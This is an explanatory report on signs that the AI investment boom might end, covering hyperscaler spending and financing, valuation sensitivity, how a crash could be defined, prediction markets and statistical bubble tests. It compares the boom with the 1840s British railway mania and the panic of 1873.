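# Warning signs that the AI investment boom is ending

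## How the AI investment boom is paid for

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on computer chips, data centers and AI companies that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies and investors have put trillions of dollars into it since 2023, expecting profits that have mostly not yet arrived. Until they do, the spending can continue only while somebody is willing to cover the difference between what AI costs and what it earns. Judging whether the boom is ending therefore requires knowing who pays whom and who covers that difference.

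### The chain of payments

The chain of payments starts with users, who pay AI developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Consumers pay for monthly chatbot subscriptions, and businesses pay for each request their software sends to a model. Developers often state their sales as annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure is well above what it actually took in over the past year. Many chatbot users pay nothing. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) put the number of users in the hundreds of millions and noted that far fewer reportedly subscribed.

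Developers rent much of their computing power, mainly from the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most data centers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). For instance, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at an Oracle site in Abilene, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. In the quarter covered by the call, Oracle delivered computing capacity equivalent to more than 300,000 AI chips to its customers. Developers also rent from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out.

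Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay chipmakers, construction firms and power suppliers. Most of the money goes on equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear and the rest on data centers. The chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, $75.2 billion of it from data centers, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of whether AI shares are in a bubble.

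A data center can't be rented out until it is built, so builders and chipmakers expect payment well before most of the revenue from users comes in. For years the hyperscalers covered this gap with profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Investors and lenders now cover a growing part of it.

Suppliers sometimes fund the boom too, through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that then buys its products. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward a $125 billion lease of Broadcom-designed chips, according to Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System. Here's What It's Saying Now*, an investment column of October 2026. Broadcom would thus provide up to about a third of the money for the lease. This is harmless if Anthropic's users eventually pay enough to cover the loan.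 Until then, outsiders cannot easily tell from the supplier's sales how much of the demand comes from users.

Because each company's spending is another's revenue, trouble at one company spreads to its suppliers and customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) makes this point about the hyperscalers in particular. Chipmakers and builders earn income from hyperscalers' orders, and developers need the capacity that hyperscalers build in order to sell anything. A hyperscaler that stopped building would hurt both its suppliers and the developers.

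### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. According to Kiplinger, the five largest cloud companies are on course to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Other totals for 2026 differ, mostly because they cover different companies.

*Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's blog (Fitzgerald, 2026), adds up the spending forecasts of four companies, excluding Oracle, and gets $720–740 billion. Those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also excludes Oracle but adds SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI developer xAI, and gets up to $828 billion. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its financial year to May 2027,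 which would bring Fitzgerald's total to roughly $810–835 billion. The years covered do not match exactly, but "more than $750 billion" looks like a safe minimum for the five companies.

The forecasts have mostly risen during the year, as Fitzgerald's figures show:

| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
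| Microsoft | over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's October forecast is $5 billion below its July one. The company attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, so a lower forecast does not necessarily mean that a company wants to spend less on AI. Expectations for later years have changed more. According to the Bank of England, analysts' consensus forecast for the five hyperscalers' spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by the following summer.

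These totals are a rough measure of spending on AI. They include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The totals also leave out large commitments. Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, most of which will show up as spending in later years, if at all. A Goldman Sachs estimate that Wang and Chen cite works from the supply side, and puts AI-related capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. The 2026 figure is in the same range as the totals for this year, which gives them some support because the method is so different.

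### From cash flow to debt and share sales

Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall with savings, borrowing or share sales.

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers could pay for their investment with their own cash. The Bank of England dates the change to 2025, when AI-focused companies first needed to invest more than they could finance internally. In its December *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years and expected about half of it to come from outside finance, mostly debt.

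Free cash flow has since fallen quickly. Fitzgerald puts the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was still positive in the third quarter. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reported in July that Alphabet's had turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Alphabet, which used to return spare cash to its shareholders, had also bought back none of its shares for two quarters in a row, and it raised just under $85 billion from new shares in the second quarter.

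Hyperscalers had sold $159 billion of bonds by the middle of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, by Kiplinger's count. The Bank of England expects them to sell over $305 billion for the full year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The November issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

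A company that sells bonds must pay interest and repay the money on a fixed date, even if its AI business is doing badly. If it sells new shares instead, it has no such obligation, but future profits are split among more owners. Lenders also charge extra interest for risk. The credit spread is the difference between the interest rate a company pays and the rate on a safe government bond of the same length. If the government pays 4% and the company pays 6%, the spread is two percentage points.

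The hyperscalers can report healthy profits and negative free cash flow in the same quarter because accountants spread the cost of a chip or server over the number of years the company expects to use it, generally six for Alphabet's servers. A company that buys $60 billion of such servers spends the cash at once but records a cost of $10 billion a year. Executives argue that the shortfall is a matter of timing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that "We can fund this plan". He may well be right, but the plan now depends on the patience of bondholders and shareholders as well as on customers, and Kiplinger's columnist is probably correct that lenders get nervous faster than customers do.

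### Triggers, vulnerabilities and indicators

Reliance on borrowed money can last for years without a crisis, so it helps to separate what starts a fall from what makes it worse. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, distinguished between triggers, the events that set off the crisis, and vulnerabilities, the weaknesses already in the system that spread and enlarged the damage (Federal Reserve, 2012). For AI, a trigger is an event or change that starts a fall in AI share prices or investment, and a vulnerability is a standing condition, such as heavy debt, that makes the fall larger.

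Worn tyres on a car, for example, are a vulnerability, though the driver may go for months without harm. A sudden downpour is a trigger, and how far the car then slides depends largely on the tread. An indicator is a number that helps to tell whether a trigger or vulnerability is present, such as the forecast chance of rain or the tread depth. If the driver decides in advance to treat any depth under three millimetres as a warning of a skid within a year, that limit is a tripwire. If the tread then measures two and a half millimetres and the year passes without a skid, the driver has had a false alarm. A false alarm about timing does not prove that the vulnerability was imaginary, because the tyres were still worn.

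Setting the limit beforehand matters because bad news is easy to explain away once it has arrived. Kiplinger's column, published on October 28, 2026, set one limit at two or more big cloud companies spending more cash than they bring in. The third-quarter results that Fitzgerald compiled two days later met it, with negative cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. This vulnerability is a reason to expect a deeper fall if one begins, but it is much less useful for predicting when that will happen.

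A large stock of AI debt is a vulnerability, and a bond sale that fails for lack of buyers could be a trigger. The Bank of England treats AI as both a possible source of new vulnerabilities, such as stock markets that depend on a few companies, and a possible trigger that exposes old ones, such as investors' borrowing.

### Why small changes in expectations move prices a lot

A share is worth what its owner can expect to get from the company in future, reduced for the wait and the risk. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for both. At a rate of 9%, a payment of 1 due in a year is worth 1/1.09 today, or about 0.92. If payments grow by 6% a year, the next one is 1.06, due in two years, and worth 1.06/1.09², or about 0.89. Each payment is worth roughly 97% of the one before it. Added up without end, the series comes to a simple formula, which holds as long as growth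 stays below the discount rate:

value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Here the cash flow is next year's. With a cash flow of 1, the value is 1/(0.09 − 0.06), or 33.3. Small changes in either rate then have large effects:

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value | Change from 33.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | 33.3 | – |
| 10% | 6% | 25 | −25% |
| 9% | 5% | 25 | −25% |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | −40% |
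| 8% | 6% | 50 | +50% |

A drawdown is a percentage fall from the latest peak. Investors call a 10% drawdown a correction and a 20% drawdown a bear market. A change of one percentage point in either rate is therefore enough to put this imaginary company in a bear market before its sales fall. The last row shows how the same arithmetic can raise prices.

The effect is so strong because most of the value comes from payments far in the future. In the starting case, the first ten years of payments account for only about 8 of the 33.3. For a company growing at 2%, a rise in the discount rate from 9% to 10% cuts the value by 12.5%, half as much. Delaying the whole stream of payments by two years also cuts the original company's value by about 16%, even though every payment eventually arrives.

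Semafor reported that Alphabet's shares dropped 7% in July after the company raised its spending forecast and disclosed negative free cash flow. In the example, widening the gap between the two rates from 3 percentage points to about 3.2 would cause a similar drop, so investors may have changed their expectations only slightly.

This formula is unsuitable for valuing a real AI company, because no company can grow by 6% forever in an economy that grows more slowly, and the formula doesn't work when next year's cash flow is negative. Analysts instead forecast and discount each year's cash flow separately, then add an estimate for everything after the last forecast year. Wang and Chen describe this method and warn that the same headline revenue growth can support very different values, depending on assumptions about computing costs, competition and how long customers stay. A company that spends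 heavily now and expects to earn later has even more of its value in the distant years, so its price is likely to be more sensitive than the example suggests.

### What each candidate trigger would change

The possible triggers are trouble in credit markets, changes in hardware prices, pressure to make money from users, user disillusionment, and security incidents. They affect share prices through different mechanisms.

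Several of the warning signs affect expected revenue. Disillusioned users cancel subscriptions or never buy them, which lowers both next year's cash flow and the growth that investors expect afterwards. A serious security incident can lead customers to suspend their use of a model or a government to restrict it. Pressure to make money can raise cash flow while lowering expected growth, because a developer that raises prices or adds advertising earns more from each user who stays but may lose others.

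The main cost is hardware, but companies also pay for electricity and for the extra safeguards that follow a security incident. If the $60 billion of servers in the earlier example last four years instead of six, the yearly cost rises from $10 billion to $15 billion. The effect of a price change depends on a company's place in the supply chain. Lower rents for AI chips save developers money but reduce neoclouds' revenue, and they may later reduce orders for chipmakers.

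The discount rate rises when government bonds pay more or when investors want a larger reward for taking risks. Higher government bond yields tend to lower nearly all share prices, so it helps to look at a share's abnormal return, the part of its movement that the whole market's movement does not explain. If an AI share that normally moves in step with the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −3%. A fall with almost no abnormal return suggests a cause outside AI. However, AI companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, so the market's movement partly reflects AI shares themselves.

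The formula leaves out whether the company can raise money, and it applies only if the company survives to collect its later payments. A neocloud that cannot refinance a maturing bond may lose its chips to its creditors even while customers are waiting to rent them. In practice, a high enough interest rate has much the same effect as being unable to borrow. CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 10% in the summer of 2026 and about 15% in mid-October, according to Kiplinger. A company that earned 12% a year on new chips could profitably borrow at 10% to buy them, but would lose money borrowing at 15%.

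A shock in one of these places usually spreads to others. Bank of England staff examined a hypothetical case in which investors lower their estimates of AI's productivity and profitability, and so expect less revenue. In the scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and companies' credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points, so the disappointment about revenue also makes borrowing more expensive.

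## Deciding what would count as the end

Someone who predicts the end of the AI boom may mean that AI shares will crash, that companies will build fewer data centers, that customers will pay less for AI, or that people will lose faith in the technology. These outcomes can happen years apart, and some may never happen. A forecaster who doesn't choose one in advance can nearly always find a sense in which the forecast came true.

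A fall in AI valuations doesn't necessarily mean that the investment boom has ended. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, argued that the bubble in AI valuations had burst, as Rogelberg reported in *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Higgins was looking at the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share. For large technology companies, it had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. But this ratio can fall even if the share price doesn't. A $300 share that earns $10 a year has a ratio of 30, and if earnings rise to $15 while the price stays the same, the ratio drops to 20. The hyperscalers raised most of their spending forecasts later in 2026, so the investment boom had not ended when Higgins made his remark.

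People may also be tempted to adjust the definition along the way. On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* first set the threshold at a 20% fall in a fund that holds the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). A trader objected that this would only take the price back three months, and the question's creator raised the threshold to 35%. The change did little harm because only one other person had placed a bet. But somebody testing an indicator could make the same change after seeing which falls it had predicted, which would make the indicator look better than it was.

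### How the outcomes come apart

The dot-com crash shows how long the gaps can be. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where many internet companies were listed, peaked at the close on March 10, 2000. It lost about a third of its value in the next five weeks, and by October 2002 it was down 78%. American companies' investment in computers, communications equipment and software kept growing until around the end of 2000, about nine months after share prices peaked. Internet use grew throughout, from about half of American adults in 2000 to roughly 60% in 2003.

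An investor who waited for investment to fall would therefore have learned of the crash most of a year late, and one who watched internet use would have seen no sign of it. The delay between a fall in share prices and a fall in investment could be shorter this time, because AI companies now depend on outside money that may become scarce when share prices fall. It could also be longer, since companies have already committed to large purchases for later years.

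Revenue can also hold up while investment falls. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on whether a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, thought it would most plausibly come in investment, while subscription revenue might mostly hold up. The OpenAI and Anthropic criteria therefore measured something he did not particularly expect to fall.

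The dollar limits also went out of date quickly. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one reader pointed out in early 2026 that OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and that both developers had probably passed their limits for 2026 within two months. By then Remmelt would have lost even if every AI company had closed for the rest of the year. A limit set as a percentage below the latest peak would have moved up with the industry.

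### What forecasters are betting on

The best-known current question is on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money. Its title is "AI bubble burst in 2026?", and ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* reproduces the rules. The answer is yes if at least three of these events happen "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which ends on December 31, 2026:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
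- SOXX, a fund of chip companies' shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at or below $1.00 an hour for five days, according to an index published by the data company Silicon Data.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks or Super Micro Computer closes 50% below its all-time high.

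Anyone can check most of these conditions, and requiring three of them makes it harder for one odd event to settle the question. But three of the six are falls in chip and hardware shares, which tend to happen together, so a crash in those shares alone would be enough. The hardware condition is also fairly easy to meet: Super Micro's shares fell by more than half from their peak in 2024, while AI spending was still rising. The phrase about 90 days is unclear too, as it could mean the time between the events or their distance from the deadline.

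Polymarket's traders put the chance of the AI bubble bursting in 2026 at 21% on June 3. By October 10 it was down to 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Most of that drop reflects the shorter time left in the year rather than greater confidence. The year had 211 days left on June 3 and 82 on October 10, so the chance would have fallen to about 9% even if the daily risk had stayed the same.

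Other questions set different limits. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* requires either a sustained 20% fall in the Magnificent Seven within three months, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that major financial media blame on an AI bubble. In March 2026, traders gave this a 25% chance. The Manifold question with the 35% limit requires the whole fall to happen within ten trading days, yet in the spring of 2026 traders gave it a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year. A 35% crash in two weeks should be far rarer than a 20% fall in three months, so at least one of these estimates was probably poor.

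The ten-day limit is a more serious problem because it would have excluded the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq fell by about 27% in its worst ten trading days, in April 2000. A fund of seven shares usually moves more than an index of thousands, but the rule is still too strict about speed. One of the Manifold commenters suggested a fall of 40% from any peak, with less than half of it recovered within a year. That is closer to what most people mean by a burst bubble, though it takes a year to confirm. A question submitted to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), uses a 30% fall, with the caveat that a burst may not be clear for six to twelve months.

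### A definition for each outcome

The definitions below use percentages rather than dollar amounts, and each requires the fall to last. The time limit runs from the date of the warning being tested.

| Outcome | It has happened when | Data source | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | The average drawdown of two funds, SOXX and the Magnificent Seven fund (MAGS), reaches 40% and then averages at least 30% over the next 60 trading days | Daily closing prices | 12 months to reach 40% |
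| Fall in capital expenditure | The combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is at least 20% below its highest quarter for two quarters in a row | Companies' quarterly reports | 24 months |
| Fall in AI revenue | The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is at least 10% below its highest quarter for two quarters in a row | Company accounts, or press reports where there are none | 24 months |
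| Loss of belief | The share of US companies that expect to use AI within six months is at least a fifth below its peak for six months | The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | 24 months |

**Share prices** are public, daily and hard to dispute. The 60-day condition matters because AI shares are volatile. Chip shares lost roughly 40% between July 2024 and April 2025, when new US tariffs frightened investors, and then recovered. The two funds include companies such as Apple and Tesla that are not mainly AI investments, and they exclude unlisted developers. A war or a rise in interest rates could also cause a 40% fall, so anyone blaming AI should first compare the fall with that of the rest of the market.

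**Capital expenditure** is the most direct measure of whether an investment boom has ended. Two quarters of spending more than 20% below the peak would count as the end. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if that remained the peak, the threshold would be about $168 billion. Requiring a drop of that size over two quarters is meant to exclude short delivery delays, like the one Microsoft blamed for its lower forecast in October. Oracle is left out because its financial quarters end in different months. The figures arrive weeks after each quarter ends and only roughly measure AI spending. Cheaper chips could also reduce spending while the companies add as much computing power as before.

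**AI revenue** shows whether customers are paying, which the whole investment depends on. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, because developers choose which figures to publish and often give annualised revenue. Money from a supplier that has invested in the developer can also inflate the total. The definition is strict, because share prices would probably crash long before it was met. Investors who had expected revenue to double would be badly disappointed if it merely stopped growing.

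**Belief** is the vaguest outcome. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* suggests waiting until five leading newspapers and magazines all say that a bubble has popped, but journalists mostly react to share prices, so this would largely measure the first outcome again. Asking investors whether there is a bubble doesn't work either, because a person can think AI shares are too expensive and still have great faith in AI. In October 2025, 54% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI shares were in a bubble, according to the background notes to the Manifold question on 2026. The Census Bureau asks companies about their own plans, which is a better guide to whether they find AI useful. However, it covers only the United States, and the answers may drift as AI becomes an unnoticed part of ordinary software.

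The limits are judgments, and someone with a different purpose could reasonably choose others. A shareholder will care most about the first outcome, while a company that builds power stations will care most about the second.

### Testing prices for explosive growth

None of these definitions requires deciding whether AI shares are overpriced today. Economists have tried to answer that from prices alone, with a method that Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published in 2011 and applied to the Nasdaq of the 1990s. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted it to AI shares. The method is built on a regression, a formula fitted to past data:

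today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent price changes + surprise

If δ is exactly 1, the price follows a random walk, in which past rises don't make the next one bigger. If δ is above 1, the expected rise grows with the price. For example, with δ at 1.01 and the constant at zero, a $100 share is expected to rise by $1 the next day and a $200 share by $2. Economists call such growth explosive, and it is what one would expect if people were buying mainly because the price had been going up.

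The test is recursive, meaning that the researcher repeats it as the data grow:

1. Estimate δ from an initial stretch of prices, then add one day and estimate it again, and continue to the end of the data.
2. Each time, subtract 1 from the estimate and multiply by the number of days. With 500 days and an estimate of 1.01, the statistic is 5. A larger number is stronger evidence of explosive growth.
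3. Date the start of the bubble to the first day when the statistic rises above a threshold that a random walk would seldom exceed.
4. Date the end to the first later day when the statistic falls below a threshold.

Phillips, Wu and Yu used the same threshold for the start and the end of an explosive phase. Sarkar and Wells argue this is a mistake, because the statistic behaves differently once prices have been through such a phase. For 500 days, their thresholds are about 0.6 for the start and 3.1 for the end. They also ignore brief spikes by requiring the statistic to stay above the first threshold for two months or below the second for one month.

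Phillips, Shi and Yu extended the original test in 2015 by varying the first day of the data as well as the last, and taking the largest statistic. This makes it easier to find several bubbles in one series. With a fixed first day, an early boom and crash stay in the data and can hide a later boom.

Changing volatility is a problem for the original test because its threshold assumes that daily surprises are always about the same size. The test counts several large rises in a row as evidence that δ is above 1, because they would be very unlikely under a random walk in a calm market, but such runs are common in a turbulent market even when δ is exactly 1. Sarkar and Wells measure the average volatility over the same period as the prices and set their thresholds using simulated prices whose volatility changes.

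Sarkar and Wells examined twelve large technology and chip companies. For 2022–2026, the original test found explosive prices in eleven of them, all except Tesla. The corrected test found them in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. For Nvidia, the original test signalled a bubble from June to November 2023, a signal that Sarkar and Wells attribute to a burst of volatility.

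They found that bubbles in TSMC, Alphabet and Micron began in September and October 2025 and were still running when the data ended in 2026. Nvidia's bubble had ended in 2024. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, whereas the same test detects one from April 1995 to September 2000.

These results are weaker than they may look. In simulations, random walks exceed the starting threshold about 10% of the time, so testing twelve ordinary shares once each would produce about one false signal on average. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a range of plausible values of δ for each share, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1. Their paper dates Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024 in one place and from November 2023 to September 2024 in another. Their method also allows only one bubble per share, so it could not have found a second one in Nvidia.

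The test is especially poor at dating the end. The Nasdaq had peaked six months before September 2000 and had lost a third of its value by April. In one of Sarkar and Wells's simulations, a faint bubble ran from 50% to 65% of the way through the data, but the average estimated end was at 44%, before the bubble had started. The estimates were much better for stronger bubbles, but nobody watching a real market knows in advance how strong a bubble is.

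### Whether profits explain the prices

A more basic objection is that prices can grow explosively because the business is doing so. If a company's profits rise by 20% a year for four years, its share price might reasonably do the same. Steady growth at that rate is just enough to cross Sarkar and Wells's starting threshold when the test uses the plain share price.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) tries to remove this effect for the Magnificent Seven. It uses data from 2006 to 2019 to estimate how each company's share price depended on its revenue and research spending per share. This gives an estimate of the price that later revenue and research would justify, and the 2015 version of the test then looks for explosive growth that they don't explain. The results differ a good deal from Sarkar and Wells's:

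| Share | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | 2015 test, unadjusted | 2015 test, adjusted for revenue and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Microsoft | Not explosive | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Tesla | Not explosive | Explosive | Explosive |
| Apple | Not explosive | Not explosive | Explosive |
| Amazon | Not explosive | Not explosive | Not explosive |
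| Meta | Not explosive | Not explosive | Not explosive |

Both papers find a bubble in Tesla in 2020–2021 and disagree mostly about its dates. Their disagreement about Alphabet and Nvidia matters more, because the evidence of a bubble in these two companies, the most closely tied to AI, disappears after accounting for revenue and research.

Higgins's reply to this kind of argument is that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". Nvidia's revenue is real, but much of it comes from the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. If they are building too much, that inflates both Nvidia's sales and its share price, so adjusting the price for sales hides the problem. Higgins also noted that a weak economy could reduce these earnings even if demand for AI held up. Adjusting for research has a similar weakness, because spending more on research raises a company's justified price whether or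 not the research pays off.

Wang and Chen explain why there is no neutral way to settle this. They compare a share's price with an estimate of its value based on expected cash flows. If the price is $150 and the estimate is $100, the share looks 50% too expensive. But if the analyst has underestimated future growth and the right value is $140, it is only about 7% too expensive. Any test for overpricing is therefore also a test of the analyst's model, as the economist Eugene Fama has long stressed. Wang and Chen suggest looking for several kinds of evidence at once, such as a widening gap between price and estimated value, explosive price growth, extreme optimism and weak revenue.

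They also think it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They see the most risk in highly valued private developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data centers, and less in the large listed companies that already earn a lot from AI. This is a problem for anyone relying on tests for explosive prices, because those tests need a long record of daily prices, which private companies and unfinished data centers don't have.

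## What ended earlier technology booms

A timeline is a simple check on explanations of a crash, because an event that came after prices or investment had turned down cannot have started the fall. People usually blame whatever was most visible at the time, such as a bankruptcy or a fraud. In the cases below, the "first mover" is the earliest change that plausibly started the fall. It is the best candidate for the trigger, though coming first doesn't prove that it was the cause. An "amplifier" is anything that made the fall larger without starting it.

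### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and lost 64% of their value by October 1849.

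Railway investment kept rising until 1847, long after share prices had begun to fall (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). It reached £44 million that year, nearly as much as the government's entire budget, and even in 1850 it was higher than in any year before 1845. Companies had already spent so much that finishing the lines and earning a little seemed better than abandoning them and earning nothing.

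The new railway companies raised money through part-paid shares. An investor might pay a £2 deposit on a £20 share and owe the other £18 whenever the company called for it. If the value of a fully paid share then rose 10% to £22, the part-paid share would be worth about £4 (£22 minus the £18 still owed), double what the investor had paid. A 10% fall would instead have wiped out the investor's £2.

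Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this leverage amplified the boom and let many schemes raise money at once. At the peak, an investor who had bought shares in every new company had gained 174%, although the market valued the railways at only about 12–18% more than their projected cost. By the end of 1845, investors in 186 new railways had paid in £15.6 million and still owed about £142 million, roughly a quarter of a year's national output.

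Nobody has established why prices began to fall in July 1845. The heaviest calls on shareholders for further payment came between 1846 and 1848, but investors could anticipate them. By early October 1845 some were already selling shares to meet calls, according to the investment firm Winton (2018). Later that month the Bank of England raised its lending rate from 2.5% to 3%, and news of the Irish potato blight arrived at about the same time. The rate rise may well have made the autumn fall worse, but it could not have started the decline, which had begun three months earlier.

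Campbell also measured how calls affected prices by comparing each share with an index of all railway shares. Across 971 calls, the abnormal return averaged −9.7% in the week of the call and −4.7% over five weeks, so about half of the initial fall was temporary. This method may understate the effect, because *The Economist* observed in 1848 that shareholders facing a call often sold a different share to pay for it. If that was also a railway share, the index fell too.

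Many people at the time blamed the fall in share prices entirely on calls, which required shareholders to pay further installments on their shares, and expected prices to rebound once companies stopped building. Odlyzko argues that this belief distracted them from the railways' poor prospects. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, operating expenses took about 50% of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast.

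Even the official forecasts had put profits at only about 7% of capital, or about £11.70 of revenue less £4.70 of running costs for every £100 a company planned to spend. In the event, revenue was 35% lower, half of it went on running costs, and the line cost £150 instead of £100. That left a profit of about £3.80, a return of about 2.5%, which was less than British government bonds paid.

Calls help to explain when prices fell, and weak earnings explain why they didn't recover. Odlyzko thinks investors had enough information by mid-1846 to know that the lines as a group would disappoint. Prices reached bottom only in 1849, when companies slashed their dividends and George Hudson, who ran several of the largest railways, was found to have falsified accounts. Many people blamed Hudson for losses that were mostly unavoidable by then. Insider fraud is an unlikely cause in any case, because surviving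 records show that insiders' investments did no better than those of other experienced investors.

A severe credit crisis also failed to stop railway construction. In the autumn of 1847 Britain came close to a general financial collapse, and *The Times* described a life-or-death battle between railways and trade. The government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limits on issuing money. Railway investment still slowed only slightly in 1848.

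### Jay Cooke and the panic of 1873

British railway shareholders had committed to pay before construction started. American railroads in the 1870s relied heavily on selling bonds as they built, so they could run out of money partway through.

Jay Cooke & Co. was a bank that became famous by selling government bonds during the Civil War. By 1869 it had taken on financing the Northern Pacific, a planned railroad from Duluth, on Lake Superior, to Seattle. The project suffered from mismanagement and construction problems. In 1872, the public learned that another railroad, the Union Pacific, had used a shell company called Crédit Mobilier to inflate its costs and collect more subsidy. The scandal made investors wary of railroads and Congress less willing to support new ones.

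*Crisis Chronicles* (2016), a history series in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, dates the trouble at Cooke's bank to at least a year before it failed. In the autumn of 1872, one of Cooke's partners complained that it was cruel to depositors to use their money to support Northern Pacific bonds. He wanted the railroad to borrow on the open market at any price, but a near panic that September had made this impossible. Cooke was therefore using deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time, to support a railroad that was years from completion. The magazine *Financial History* (2025) attributes the failure at least partly to bonds that Cooke couldn't sell in an economy that was already slowing.

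The first American failures came in early September 1873 (Earle, 2023, *The Panic of 1873*). The New York Security and Warehouse Company stopped payments because of its involvement with a struggling railroad, and the brokerage Kenyon, Cox & Company closed on September 13 because of its involvement with another. Jay Cooke & Company suspended payments on September 18, after two weeks of withdrawals by depositors. The New York Stock Exchange closed two days later and stayed shut for ten days. The average interest rate on call loans, which lenders can demand back at any time, rose from 4.6% in August to 61.2% in September.

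Historians disagree about whether the crisis began in Europe, where the Vienna stock exchange had crashed in May. Europeans owned many American railroad bonds, so a shock there could have cut off the railroads' funding. But Nitschke (2018), in *Theory and History of Financial Crises*, notes that interest rates rose from 5% to 7% after the Vienna crash and had fallen to 3% by mid-August. The crash is therefore unlikely to have been the immediate trigger. Still, Europeans may have stopped wanting bonds in unfinished American railroads even though short-term credit was cheap.

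Nitschke treats Cooke's bankruptcy as a sudden shock, made worse by the bank's strong reputation. But investors had been worrying about railroads for some time. Mixon (2008), in *The Crisis of 1873*, studied the prices of shares, bonds and options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Option prices showed that investors grew more worried about a large fall in share prices before the crash, especially at the companies with the most debt. Mixon concludes that investors were watching the risks rather than caught up in a mania. Both accounts can be true, because investors could have known which railroads were weak without knowing how much Cooke's bank had lent them.

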